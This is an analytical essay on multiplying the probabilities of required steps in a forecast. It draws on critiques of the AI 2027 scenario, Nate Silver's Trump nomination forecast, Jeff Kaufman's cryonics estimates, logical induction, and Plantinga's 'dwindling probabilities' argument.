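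Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, called the story "a house of improbable longshots". It reminded him of the Linda problem, in which people judge a conjunction to be more likely than one of its parts. For illustration, he supposed that the darker ending required eight conditions, gave each a 5% chance, and treated them as independent for simplicity. The product is 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹, or about one in 26 billion.

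The longshots Marcus named included making AI reliable, very specific political choices, and humans losing without a fight. He called 5% generous but didn't defend it for each condition. If each had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the product would be 0.4%, a hundred million times his result. That is still small, so he didn't need such low probabilities to show that the exact story was unlikely.

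The scenario's authors agree that it was. Eli Lifland, one of them, said in the AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they tried to get the most important points right and then filled in details they knew were improbable. For example, they had to choose particular goals for the AIs, and he recalled giving their choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

Their core forecast was that AI would automate its own development and then surpass people at all intellectual work, with 2027 as the most likely year. That forecast doesn't depend on a particular set of goals or a biological weapon. Marcus argued that if any one longshot failed to arrive on time, the whole timeline would move back. But a late step would make the dated story false and only delay the core forecast. The product of his probabilities is therefore very little evidence about whether AGI will arrive within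 ten years, which he couldn't rule out.

He had a better case against the date, and the group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, has used a conjunctive argument about it too. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the group's reply, supposes a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. None of these is likely enough to belong in a story made up of the most likely events, but if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is only 34%. Partly for this reason, the authors' median dates were somewhat later than 2027. Lifland made a similar point about surprises. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely version of any given month leaves it out, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%.

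Early results suggested that the scenario was somewhat too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, though they judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. Meanwhile, their forecasts moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for the "automated coder" milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone, an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

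By November 2026 the forecasts were close to the original date again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A superhuman AI researcher is, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

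Their main new evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If this is right, AI was speeding up research five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and colleagues had not expected this. Even in their most aggressive model, the probability of such a large effect by that date was less than 4%.

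METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Still, the new forecasts seriously challenge Marcus's view that the scenario was almost certainly too early "by years if not decades". They don't make the story he criticised likely, because a 35–65% chance of the central development is compatible with almost no chance of that exact ending. The forecast of a superhuman researcher is also conditional on no large slowdown, so estimating its overall probability requires estimating the chance of avoiding one.

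### What a list can expose

People who make a single overall guess can overlook a doubtful requirement. Someone guessing whether Mary will go shopping on Sunday may think of her empty fridge, say 80%, and never consider the shop's opening hours. If the shop opens only one Sunday in four, the probability can't be more than 25%. This limit follows from the fact that Mary can't shop when the shop is shut, so it requires no multiplication and holds whether or not the requirements are independent.

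Steve Newman, another critic of AI 2027, found a requirement of this kind in its forecast. According to the AI Futures Project's summary of the dispute, its members thought that reaching superintelligence might take a hundred years without AI's help but only about a year with it, and assumed that research would eventually go 250 times faster. Newman used Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how the slow parts of a process limit the whole, to object that nearly every part of the research would have to speed up by about that much. If 1% of the work stays at its old pace, the whole can go at most 100 times faster. For a 250-fold speed-up, less than 0.4% of the work can stay at its old pace.

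The project endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He argued that if the AIs are better than the best human researchers, they can do whatever those researchers could do, so a variety of difficult tasks won't hold them back. But he agreed that a shortage of computing power for experiments could matter a great deal, and thought the important question was to what extent better researchers could work around it. He guessed that a typical employee of an AI company uses computing power about a tenth as well as the best employee, and that much more capable AIs might make experiments over a hundred times more useful with the same computers.

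## The charge that such arguments are a fallacy, and the replies

Listing an event's requirements can expose a weak point that a single guess would miss, but it can also make a likely event look almost impossible. Yudkowsky thinks this happens so often that people should stop multiplying the probabilities in such lists. He gave two examples, a forecast about Donald Trump and an estimate about reviving people frozen after death.

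### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, wrote an article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". Arbital lists the stages as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire" (the first two states to vote), "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each stage. He multiplied the six chances to get 1/64, or about a 2% chance of Trump winning the Republican nomination for president.

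By March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures of 50% for each remaining stage implied a 25% chance that he would pass both, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, gave him about 75%. Yudkowsky accepted that a low probability might have been reasonable in August, since Trump's success surprised many people. He objected to giving a candidate who had already passed four stages only a 50% chance at each of the last two.

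Trump's chances on the PredictIt market soon fell, from 67% to 44% in the week to 1 April, according to Athavaley (2016) in *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops*. If Yudkowsky had written then, the gap between Silver's figures and the market would have been about 20 points instead of 50. Trump still won the nomination, reaching 1,238 delegates on 26 May, one more than he needed (Fortune, 2016).

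Silver examined his error that month and wrote, "We didn't just get unlucky" (quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*). He thought most of the problem might be that his early forecasts were not based on a statistical model. Morris (2016) explains in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that FiveThirtyEight had turned "subjective odds" into percentages because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and had produced too little data for a formal model. Silver pointed out that a single event is weak evidence of whether a probability was right, but he still concluded that his forecasts had been overconfident.

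With hindsight, Silver thought 10–12% would have been a better starting figure. A reader of Wang (2016), *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, traced this range to six or eight earlier candidates whom Silver considered similar to Trump and who had all lost. If a forecaster initially considers every success rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible, then after n failures and no successes, the next candidate's chance of success is 1/(n + 2), which is 12.5% for six failures and 10% for eight. The reader noted that a forecaster could instead have started from 1/16, because about sixteen candidates were running, and the failures would have lowered it further. Sam Wang, who ran a rival forecasting site, objected that a number chosen after the event gives "the appearance of rigor, but not the substance".

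Small changes to the stage probabilities would have been enough to reach Silver's revised figure. Raising all six from 50% to 70% makes the result more than seven times as large, bringing it to about 12%, and a forecaster working from impressions can't easily tell 50% from 70%.

### Thirty-one ways for cryonics to fail

Yudkowsky also criticized an estimate of the chance that cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them, would work. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), Jeff Kaufman tried to decide whether to pay about $300 a year for it. He reasoned that guaranteed revival would be worth about $10,000 a year to him, so he would sign up if the chance of success was at least 1 in 33.

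Kaufman listed 31 ways cryonics could fail for him, from botched paperwork to nobody in the future wanting to run a simulation of him. In the version he posted on LessWrong, *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* (2011), he gave himself a 14% chance of being frozen properly, a 20% chance of then staying frozen, and a 7% chance of revival after that. With a further 5% for anything he had missed, the chance of success came to 1 in 567.

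Yudkowsky called Kaufman's argument an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. He said Kaufman had, "at great length", multiplied unconditional probabilities and ignored alternative routes.

### Imagining that the earlier steps succeeded

The first error Yudkowsky lists is using a step's overall probability where the chain rule requires its probability given the earlier steps. He suspected that Silver made this error by imagining the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates in the spring, instead of a Trump who had just won a string of contests.

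A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in August a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that Trump is an ordinary outsider, with a 45% chance of passing each stage, and a 10% chance that he is an unusually strong candidate, with a 95% chance. The overall probability of passing any one stage is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.95, which is exactly 50%. Multiplying that by itself six times gives Silver's 1.6%, but the correct answer is

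0.9 × 0.45⁶ + 0.1 × 0.95⁶ ≈ 8%

Each success makes it more likely that Trump is the strong candidate, so the conditional probabilities of the six stages rise: about 50%, 55%, 62%, 71%, 79% and 86%. After four successes, the chance of passing both remaining stages is about 68%. The same forecaster can therefore give Trump 8% in August and 68% in March without contradiction, and higher market odds later don't by themselves show that a low early forecast was foolish.

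But nobody has shown that Silver made this mistake. Later stages can also be harder, for instance if a candidate's opponents unite against him, and that might have offset some of the evidence from his earlier wins. Silver did raise his estimate as the race went on. By early January, according to Morris, he gave Trump a 12 or 13% chance. Iowa hadn't voted yet, so at least four stages remained, and the original figures implied a chance of no more than about 6%.

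The accusation is wrong about Kaufman. He had written in a footnote that each probability was conditional on none of the earlier failures having happened. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business was the chance of that happening given that society had not collapsed. In his 2016 reply, he wondered whether Yudkowsky had missed this because it was in a footnote.

Yudkowsky also makes a subtler point that is not addressed in the footnote. Even people who know they should use conditional probabilities may change their minds too little when they imagine a success rather than see it. Kaufman agreed that this was a weakness of the method and a reason to take its results less seriously. He had tried to allow for it by giving only a 5% chance that simulating him would be too expensive, because a society able to get that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers.

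One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where someone reposted Yudkowsky's argument, doubted that anyone could do this thoroughly. By Kaufman's figures, he had only about a 3% chance of being frozen and staying frozen. If that happened, the commenter reasoned, Kaufman should look for an explanation, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. Someone would then be more likely to have developed the technology to read a frozen brain, which Kaufman had rated at even odds. The commenter thought most of the later probabilities of failure would fall, but that searching for such explanations at each of some thirty steps would be daunting.

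This is probably the best criticism of Kaufman's estimate, but correcting the revival steps alone could not have changed his decision. Even if revival were certain once he was safely in storage, his overall chance would be roughly 1 in 37, still short of his threshold of 1 in 33. A corrected estimate would reach that threshold only if he had also been too pessimistic about freezing or storage.

### Steps that can be skipped

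Yudkowsky also warns that people treat optional steps as required. He didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's forecast, though it may have mattered a great deal. According to Arbital's later version of his argument, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that was supposed to be the sixth.

The last two stages are alternative routes to the nomination if a majority of delegates guarantees it and a candidate without a majority can still win at the convention. With Silver's 50% figure for each stage, Trump has a 50% chance of winning outright. In the other half of cases, he has a 50% chance of winning at the convention, which adds 25%. The total is 75%, about the same as the market's figure in March.

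The close match is a coincidence, and Silver may have thought that the party could stop even a candidate with a majority. But gamblers treated the convention as another way for Trump to win. In early April, according to the National Constitution Center, Betfair gamblers put the chance of a contested convention at 80% and the chance of Trump's nomination at 47%. Even if he was certain to win an uncontested convention, that would account for only 20 of the 47 points, and the other 27 had to come from a contested one. The gap between 25% and 75% could therefore have come from poor conditioning, a mistaken list of requirements, or both.

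Kaufman replied that he had left out alternative routes because he knew of no good ones. His main route was for someone to scan his brain and simulate it. Doctors might instead revive his body, but the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic, and he thought that obstacle alone put the chance of this below 0.1%. Other suggestions, such as copies of him in other universes, seemed even less likely to him.

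Some items on his list did look optional, though. One was a 30% chance that his own cryonics company would go out of business, listed separately from a 15% chance that all of them would. Another company could take over the bodies, so one company's failure would not necessarily prevent revival. In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012), Kaufman fixed this by asking for the chance that each problem "happens and this keeps you from being revived". With that wording, people should give a problem a lower probability if there is a way around it, and the list can stay a simple chain.

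### Middling numbers

Yudkowsky also says that people tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make anything look unlikely. Suppose an outcome has ten steps, each with a true conditional probability of 95%. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a cautious person estimates 80% for each, the result is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Each estimate is only 15 percentage points too low, but the final answer is less than a fifth of what it should be.

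This explains how caution can produce an overconfident conclusion. One forum commenter thought Yudkowsky's warning was misplaced, because people are more often overconfident than underconfident. But someone who gives each step an 80% chance when 95% is correct is underconfident about the steps and therefore overconfident that the whole chain will fail, putting the chance of failure at 89% instead of 40%. Yudkowsky thinks readers who have learned about overconfidence are especially prone to this mistake. To match the market in March, someone had to give Trump about an 80% chance in one of the two remaining stages and 90% in the other, which would have sounded reckless to anyone trying to be modest.

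However, estimates that are too close to the middle don't always make the combined probability too low. If three steps each have a true probability of 5%, the chance of all three is 1 in 8,000. Someone who estimates 20% for each gets 1 in 125, which is 64 times too high. The bias lowers the answer only when most of the steps are likely. Marcus gave 5% to each of his eight conditions for the darker ending of *AI 2027*, so if those figures were wrong, it was not because they were too close to the middle.

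Listing many possible routes to an outcome can make its probability too high, which is the opposite of the problem with listing many required steps. In the discussion of *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* on LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that if nobody will give any step more than 99%, a list of a hundred steps comes to at most 37%. If nobody will give any route less than 1%, a list of a hundred independent routes comes to at least 63%. Someone who prefers one answer can therefore choose the kind of list that favours it.

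Kaufman's first estimate was very sensitive to this sort of caution. The geometric mean of his 31 figures is about 82% per step. Raising that by eight points, to 90%, would give 1 in 26 for the whole list, and he would have signed up. At 95% it would give about 1 in 5. This doesn't show that he was wrong, since some of his low figures had reasons behind them.

His revised list shows that splitting an outcome into many steps doesn't force everyone towards a tiny number. On a bus in December 2012, he and five others went through 24 possible causes of failure. Each person chose a number before hearing the others', to limit their influence on one another. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a thousand.

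| Person | Overall chance of success | Chance that current freezing methods preserve too little |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 65% | 0% |
| Jim | 20% | 35% |
| Mick | 11% | 15% |
| Julia | 4% | 60% |
| Ben | 2% | 33% |
| Kaufman | 0.07% | 95% |

Kelly had to give the steps a typical success rate of about 98% to end up at 65%. Kaufman's low answer depended heavily on the extreme figure of 5% he gave for the chance that freezing methods preserve enough. He chose it mainly because a neuroscientist had argued that these methods irretrievably destroy many details of the connections between brain cells. Using Ben's 33% instead would have raised his estimated chance of success from 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 110.

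### Adding steps to suit a conclusion

Yudkowsky also warns that a sceptic who wants a low number will be tempted to add more steps. Kaufman identified him as the commenter who in 2012 dismissed the revised list as a "bias-manipulating 'unpacking' trick". The commenter wrote that the author could equally make success sound almost certain by lumping the failures into one or two big categories and dividing the ways to succeed into many small ones.

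Kaufman disliked the suggestion that he had wanted a low number. He had friends and family he would have loved to save, he had set his threshold before building the model, and two friends had nearly persuaded him that cryonics would work. One reply to the comment about unpacking also made a reasonable case for long lists. People tend to overlook what could go wrong with a plan, so listing both ways to fail and ways to succeed should be better than listing neither.

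An extra step does no harm if its probability is conditional on the earlier steps. If a sceptic lists "the company goes bankrupt" and then "the company can't pay its bills", the second item should add almost no chance of failure. Kaufman explained this to the people on the bus before they began. But people may give a repeated item another 10% or 20% because it sounds like a separate problem. A reader can test for this by merging some of the items and asking for the numbers again. If the answer changes a lot, the person's estimates are inconsistent, whatever their motives.

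Kaufman's original list had a fault of this kind. It contained four separate entries for "other" failures, with probabilities of 35%, 30%, 40% and 5%. A LessWrong commenter sorted Kaufman's 31 items into eight categories and found that the "other" entries together gave a 74% chance of failure. Without them, Kaufman's estimated chance of success would have been about 1 in 147. Kaufman later agreed that this was a problem and reduced the allowance for other failures in his revised list.

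The commenter set "other" to zero, reasoning that the list was complete, and arrived at a 29% chance of success. Another commenter doubted that anyone should round the chance of an unforeseen problem down to zero. The first commenter also admitted that their estimate of a 5% chance that a person is more than their brain was high because they had started from Kaufman's 20%.

Critics did find an error in the Kaufman estimate that Yudkowsky attacked, but it was not one of the two errors Yudkowsky had alleged. Correcting it didn't make cryonics look promising, because Kaufman had meanwhile become more pessimistic about freezing. Nobody yet knows whether anyone will be revived, so the outcome can't settle the dispute.

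### A theorem with a bad name

One LessWrong commenter jokingly described a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule of probability is false. Since the chain rule is a theorem, a probability estimate that is too low must come from a bad input or from a listed step that isn't necessary. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had pointed to real mistakes of both kinds, but that many people remembered only the fallacy's name.

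The commenter also showed that conditioning can make later steps less likely. Suppose an AI company has fixed three problems, but each only after something went wrong. If the company must prevent the next problem before it first occurs, this record is discouraging. It is therefore also a mistake to raise every later probability simply because the earlier steps succeeded.

Several people on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the word "fallacy". One said it was unclear whether the fallacy was breaking an event into stages or making the particular mistakes that Yudkowsky listed. This commenter thought Yudkowsky had at least tried to identify a mistake in Silver's argument, but had attacked Kaufman's only for having many stages. Another thought the unsupported attack on Kaufman was a separate fault from the choice of name. A third replied that the two were linked, because once a pattern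 of reasoning is named as a fallacy, people can dismiss an argument by pointing out that it fits the pattern.

The objection is fair. Arbital's own description of the category says that calling something a fallacy asserts that people shouldn't think that way. But Yudkowsky's list describes several ways of choosing bad inputs, and a critic who suspects one of them can say which step is wrong and what its probability should be. Without those details, the accusation is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show that the estimate is too low.

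The accusation can also be made against people who fear AI. Some of them argue that safety is very unlikely because a couple of dozen things will change once AI becomes more powerful than people, and developers must handle all of them correctly at the first attempt. If each of 24 changes has a 95% chance of going well, multiplying gives only a 29% chance that all of them do. Sceptics compare this argument with a list someone might once have made of what an image generator must learn, such as hands, birds and pleasing colours. Those tasks turned out not to be independent, and image generators now exist. A defender can answer that the developers of image generators had many attempts, because a badly drawn hand did no harm. This is the right kind of answer because it addresses the particular steps and their conditional probabilities.

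### Whether to stop multiplying altogether

Yudkowsky also wrote that he had never used this style of reasoning and didn't recommend it to anyone. In the Arbital version, he argued that if even Silver couldn't use it successfully, nobody should try, and called it "a doomed methodology".

His two examples can't support such a general rule. One is an election in which an outcome to which Silver had given a 2% probability occurred. This counts against Silver's forecast, since the outcome was five or six times as probable under his revised figure, but one result can't show how often forecasts of this type fail. The other example has no result. Kaufman rightly asked for more cases in which the method had succeeded or failed. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting competition, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time and that nobody there considered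 it inaccurate. That is only one person's recollection, but Yudkowsky offered no data to the contrary.

Kaufman's own example of success came from business, where companies often estimate what share of people will complete a process by estimating the share who get through each step. If 20% of visitors to a shop's website choose a product, 25% of those go to the checkout, and 60% of those pay, then 3% of visitors buy something. Kaufman said such estimates do much better than guessing the final rate directly.

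The comparison supports the arithmetic more than it supports forecasts about unprecedented events. A shop can count how many of the people who reached the checkout paid, so its figures are automatically conditional, and they come from thousands of cases. Forecasters have no such set of cases for civilisations developing superintelligent AI. Silver had a few earlier elections, and Kaufman had no cases in which anyone had been revived. Their lists organised their guesses but didn't supply measured probabilities.

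A list of steps may be unnecessary when there is better evidence about the whole outcome. Wang judged Trump's chances from opinion polls, which had shown Trump in the lead for months. In the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, Wang said that the nomination was nearly inevitable by early February. Silver could have given more weight to the same polls. But no poll or past record measures the probability of an AI takeover so directly, so a forecaster who refuses to list its requirements has to rely on a general impression.

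Relying on a general impression doesn't avoid conditional probabilities either. Someone who gives an outcome a 60% chance, and agrees that it requires ten steps, is committed to conditional probabilities whose product is at least 60%. Writing them down lets other people check whether they are believable. If the person's figures for the steps multiply to 11%, either the overall guess or the figures must change. Yudkowsky is right that the overall guess may be the better of the two, so automatically replacing it with the product would be a mistake. His advice makes sense as a warning against trusting a small product on its own, but refusing to list the steps at all would lose a useful check.

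A reader of a later essay on the fallacy parodied the general rule by multiplying six guesses to argue against multiplying along a list. The reader gave a forecaster a 90% chance of not underestimating the first of six probabilities, then 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the others, because each was harder to think about than the last. Multiplying these gives an 8% chance that the forecaster built a correct model.

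### Why correlation may matter more than extra routes

The essay that prompted this parody is more careful. Its author was 75% confident that its claims were largely correct. The author hadn't seen good evidence that multiplying the probabilities of stages gives low answers in practice, but expected it to for a theoretical reason. The author also thought that critics worry too much about alternative routes and too little about correlations between the stages.

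The essay argues that in most disputes the outcome is unlikely to happen except through the listed stages. If 90% of an outcome's probability runs through those stages, ignoring the rest makes the estimate only a tenth too low. Ignoring correlation can cause a much larger error. In the two-candidate model of Trump's chances, it lowered the estimate from 8% to 1.6%. But the size of each error depends on the list, and ignoring extra routes can matter a good deal too. Treating Silver's last two stages as requirements, when they were really alternatives, would lower the estimate from 75% to 25%.

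The essay gives two reasons why people underestimate correlation even when they try to condition properly. One is that the same habit of thought affects many of their estimates. Someone who believes that technology always advances gradually may doubt both that an AI will suddenly become much more capable and that it could suddenly seize power. When that person supposes that the sudden advance has happened, the belief in gradual change ought to weaken, which would make the seizure of power more plausible. People tend to alter the one fact they were told to suppose and leave the underlying belief alone. (The essay's evidence for this, a set of correlations among reviewers of Carlsmith's report on AI risk, is weak by its author's own account.)

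The other reason is that people often make these estimates because somebody disagrees with them. If a rival expected each stage and the sceptic didn't, then every stage that happens is evidence that the rival understands the subject better. The essay compares this with a trader who bets against the market and loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. Even if the reasons for the three bets were unrelated, the trader should be more hesitant to bet against the market on Boeing on Thursday. The losses suggest that the market is better informed than the trader, even though they don't show how to value Boeing.

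Suppose the sceptic gives every stage a 50% chance of success, the rival gives every stage 90%, and the sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival's figures are right. If four stages succeed, that outcome is (0.9/0.5)⁴, or about 10.5, times as likely on the rival's figures as on the sceptic's. The sceptic should now think there is about a 54% chance that the rival is right, and should give the fifth stage about a 72% chance instead of 50%. The sceptic can make this update without understanding the rival's reasons.

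This argument assumes that the rival really did expect the stages more than the sceptic did, and that the sceptic was initially willing to give the rival some credence. It also matters how the sceptic chose whom to listen to. If sixteen people guess at random whether each of four things will happen, one of them will on average get all four right, so a perfect record deserves less trust if its owner was chosen after the results were known. And the argument raises only the probabilities of the later stages, so it gives the sceptic no reason to think the first stage is likely.

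### The appeal to logical induction

The essay supports its second reason with a mathematical result about logical inductors. A logical inductor is an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. By definition, no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose an efficient program prints an endless list of statements that are consistent with one another and with the reasoner's axioms. Write φₙ for the nth statement. The result is that

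P(φₙ | φ₁ and φ₂ and … and φₙ₋₁) → 1 as n grows

So if the reasoner supposes that every earlier statement on the list is true, it eventually becomes almost certain of the next one, because it learns to trust the program. This holds even if the statements are logically independent and the reasoner originally thought each of them unlikely.

The proof combines two known properties of logical inductors. Conditioning a logical inductor on the statements as they appear produces another logical inductor whose axioms include the whole list, so every statement on the list is provable from those axioms. Logical inductors also learn to give probabilities close to 1 to an efficiently generated list of provable statements, even before they have found the proofs.

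A similar result in ordinary probability is easier to see. Suppose a reasoner thinks there is at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that every statement on an endless list is true. By the chain rule, the product of all the conditional probabilities must then be at least 1/1,000. Ten factors of 1/2 multiply to 1/1,024, so at most nine of the conditional probabilities can be 50% or lower. Similarly, only a limited number can be at or below 90%, 99% or any other level short of 100%, so the conditional probabilities must approach 1.

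The calculation also shows that the theorem implies little about a sceptic's list. Nine factors of 50% are compatible with the theorem, and Silver had only six. The theorem describes what happens in the limit and doesn't determine how soon trust should develop. It also assumes that an efficient program generates the mathematical statements, whereas the requirements for an AI takeover are events in the world that a person usually picks one at a time. The result does show that a good reasoner can learn from a run of surprises without knowing what caused them, but a forecaster with six requirements still has to judge how much each success should raise the next probability.

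## The same argument in philosophy and law

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason* that a person who doubts their own judgement, then doubts that doubt, and so on, should end up believing nothing. He began with mathematics, where the rules are certain but people make mistakes in applying them, so even an expert should be slightly less than sure of a new proof. The expert's estimate of how often they make mistakes could also be wrong, which calls for another doubt, and then another. Hume thought each doubt must reduce the expert's confidence until none was left, because "No finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated *in infinitum*". He didn't expect anyone to stop believing things, because he thought people can no more help judging than breathing.

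Hume's claim about endless decreases is false as it stands. The product 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 and so on shrinks with every factor but never falls below 0.89. The standard objection, which Thomas Reid made in the eighteenth century, is that a further check need not lower confidence. *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* (Millican, 2018) illustrates this with someone who will lose $1,000 if they solve a quadratic equation incorrectly. They think they get such equations right 95% of the time, so they should pay up to $50 to insure against a mistake. If they check their records and find that the figure is really 97%, they should become more confident and pay at most $30. If the check instead leaves them thinking that 90% and 100% are equally likely, the average is still 95%, so their confidence should stay the same.

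Millican adds that nobody is obliged to keep repeating the doubt. It makes sense to check how often one has solved equations correctly, but hardly anyone has a record of how accurate those checks are, and without new information there is no basis for another round of doubt.

### Plantinga's dwindling probabilities

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga used a much shorter series of doubts in *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000). Though a Christian himself, he was criticizing the attempt to show from ordinary historical evidence that Christianity is probably true. In the section *Why Necessary?*, he introduces his method with the example of a party. There is a 90% chance that Paul is there, and a 90% chance that Eleonore is there if Paul is, so the chance that Eleonore is there is at least 81%. If Vonnie has an 80% chance of being there given that Eleonore is, and Jim a 95% chance given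 that Vonnie is, the chance that Jim is there is at least about 62%.

The historical argument starts from background knowledge (what nearly everyone accepts) and leads to the central Christian claims. For Plantinga, these are that people need salvation, that Jesus was God incarnate, that his death atoned for sin, and that salvation is open to everyone. He gives each step a probability conditional on the earlier steps, as the chain rule requires.

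| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| God exists | at least 0.9 |
| God would make some kind of revelation to humankind | 0.9 to 1 |
| Jesus's teachings can sensibly be extended to the central claims | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| In raising him, God endorsed his teachings | 0.9 |
| The extension of those teachings to the central claims is true | 0.7 to 0.9 |

Multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.21. The midpoints give about 0.34, which Plantinga reported as 0.35. He considered these figures generous, and suspected that nobody could really estimate the probability of the resurrection on historical grounds. If that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and the other factors stay at their lowest figures, the product could be anything from 0 to 0.36.

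Plantinga called this the "principle of dwindling probabilities". He said people who argue this way treat each intermediate conclusion as settled once they have made it seem likely, when they should carry the remaining doubt forward. He thought agnosticism would be the sensible response if background knowledge were all anyone had. But he believed Christians have another source of knowledge, the work of the Holy Spirit, so the weakness of the historical argument didn't trouble him.

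Plantinga's product is a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion, whereas the product for a list of requirements is an upper bound. In his example, there is an 81% chance that Eleonore and Paul both go to the party, but Eleonore might go without Paul. If there is a 50% chance that she would go without him, her overall probability of going is 86%. A lower bound of 0.21 therefore shows only that this line of argument fails to establish that Christianity is probable, not that Christianity is improbable. Plantinga was similarly cautious, concluding that the central claims are "not terribly unlikely".

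### Swinburne's defence of long arguments

Plantinga had modelled the argument on the work of the Oxford philosopher Richard Swinburne, who replied in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*. Swinburne pointed out that a full calculation has to include the other routes to the conclusion. God might, for example, have raised Jesus to endorse what the church would later teach, even if that teaching wasn't a sensible extension of what Jesus himself taught. Plantinga had acknowledged that other routes could exist but had not tried to estimate their probabilities.

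Swinburne also objected that the principle would threaten any long argument in history or science. He thought that if someone takes 90 of 100 widgets at random and finds that all 90 are red, there should be about a 90% chance that the other ten are red too. That conclusion requires ten further things to be true, so each must have a conditional probability of about 99%. His estimate is reasonable, because if every number of red widgets from 0 to 100 was equally likely beforehand, the probability is 91/101, or just over 90%. A page of a good biography of Julius Caesar may likewise contain dozens of statements that are probably all true, because they fit together and the evidence for them is good.

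The widget example shows that a long argument can have a probable conclusion, but not that Plantinga's figures were too low. To challenge those figures, Swinburne and others had to show that he had left out evidence.

### Evidence that works backwards

Timothy McGrew gave the best-known reply in *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* (2004), and he and Lydia McGrew defended it further in *On the historical argument* (2006). In *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* (2018), Lydia McGrew summarises it as the charge that Plantinga confused a prior probability, assigned before considering a piece of evidence, with a posterior probability, assigned after. Plantinga estimated the probability that God exists without using the testimony about the resurrection. But if that testimony is good evidence that God raised Jesus, it is also evidence that God exists. The earlier estimate is then out of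 date and can't limit the later ones.

Plantinga's party guests can show how this works. Suppose Eleonore never goes to a party without Paul. There is a 50% chance that Paul will go, and if he does, a 50% chance that she will too, so her chance of going is 25%. Then a friend at the party sends a message that Eleonore is there. The friend had an 80% chance of sending it if Eleonore was there, and a 1% chance of sending it by mistake if she wasn't.

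| Who is there | Chance before the message | Chance of the message in that case | Both together | Chance after the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Eleonore | 25% | 80% | 20% | 96.4% |
| Only Paul | 25% | 1% | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| Neither | 50% | 1% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

The last column divides each figure in the previous column by that column's total, 20.75%. Eleonore's chance rises from 25% to 96%. The message didn't mention Paul, but his chance rises from 50% to almost 98%, because she wouldn't be there without him. Probabilities still dwindle along the chain, but Eleonore is now only about one percentage point less likely to be there than Paul. Someone who kept Paul at 50% would wrongly conclude that Eleonore's chance can't exceed 50%.

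The size of the effect depends on how reliable the message is. If the friend had a 40% chance of sending it by mistake, Paul's probability would rise only to 60% and Eleonore's to 40%.

Biola University's *Problem of Dwindling Probabilities* says that Plantinga accepted McGrew's analysis and maintained that he had objected only to how Swinburne first presented the argument. Swinburne answered that he had always introduced new historical evidence at each stage, but admitted that he hadn't originally set this out in terms of probability. In print, however, Plantinga still argued in *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities* (2006) that an agnostic who gives God's existence a 50% chance can't give the resurrection much more than 50%. This is correct if the agnostic has already taken the testimony about the resurrection into account. Otherwise, it repeats the mistake of keeping Paul at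 50%.

Plantinga also had an answer that doesn't depend on the arithmetic. In *Rationality and public evidence* (2001), he argued that even a probability of 90% would not justify the firm belief that faith involves. Someone who hears that there is a 90% chance of rain should believe that rain is very likely, not that it will rain. He also argued that a belief doesn't need support from public evidence. A suspect who clearly remembers hiking alone at the time of a crime knows that they are innocent, even if all the police evidence points to their guilt. These arguments may show that Christians don't need the historical case, but they don't show that the case is weak.

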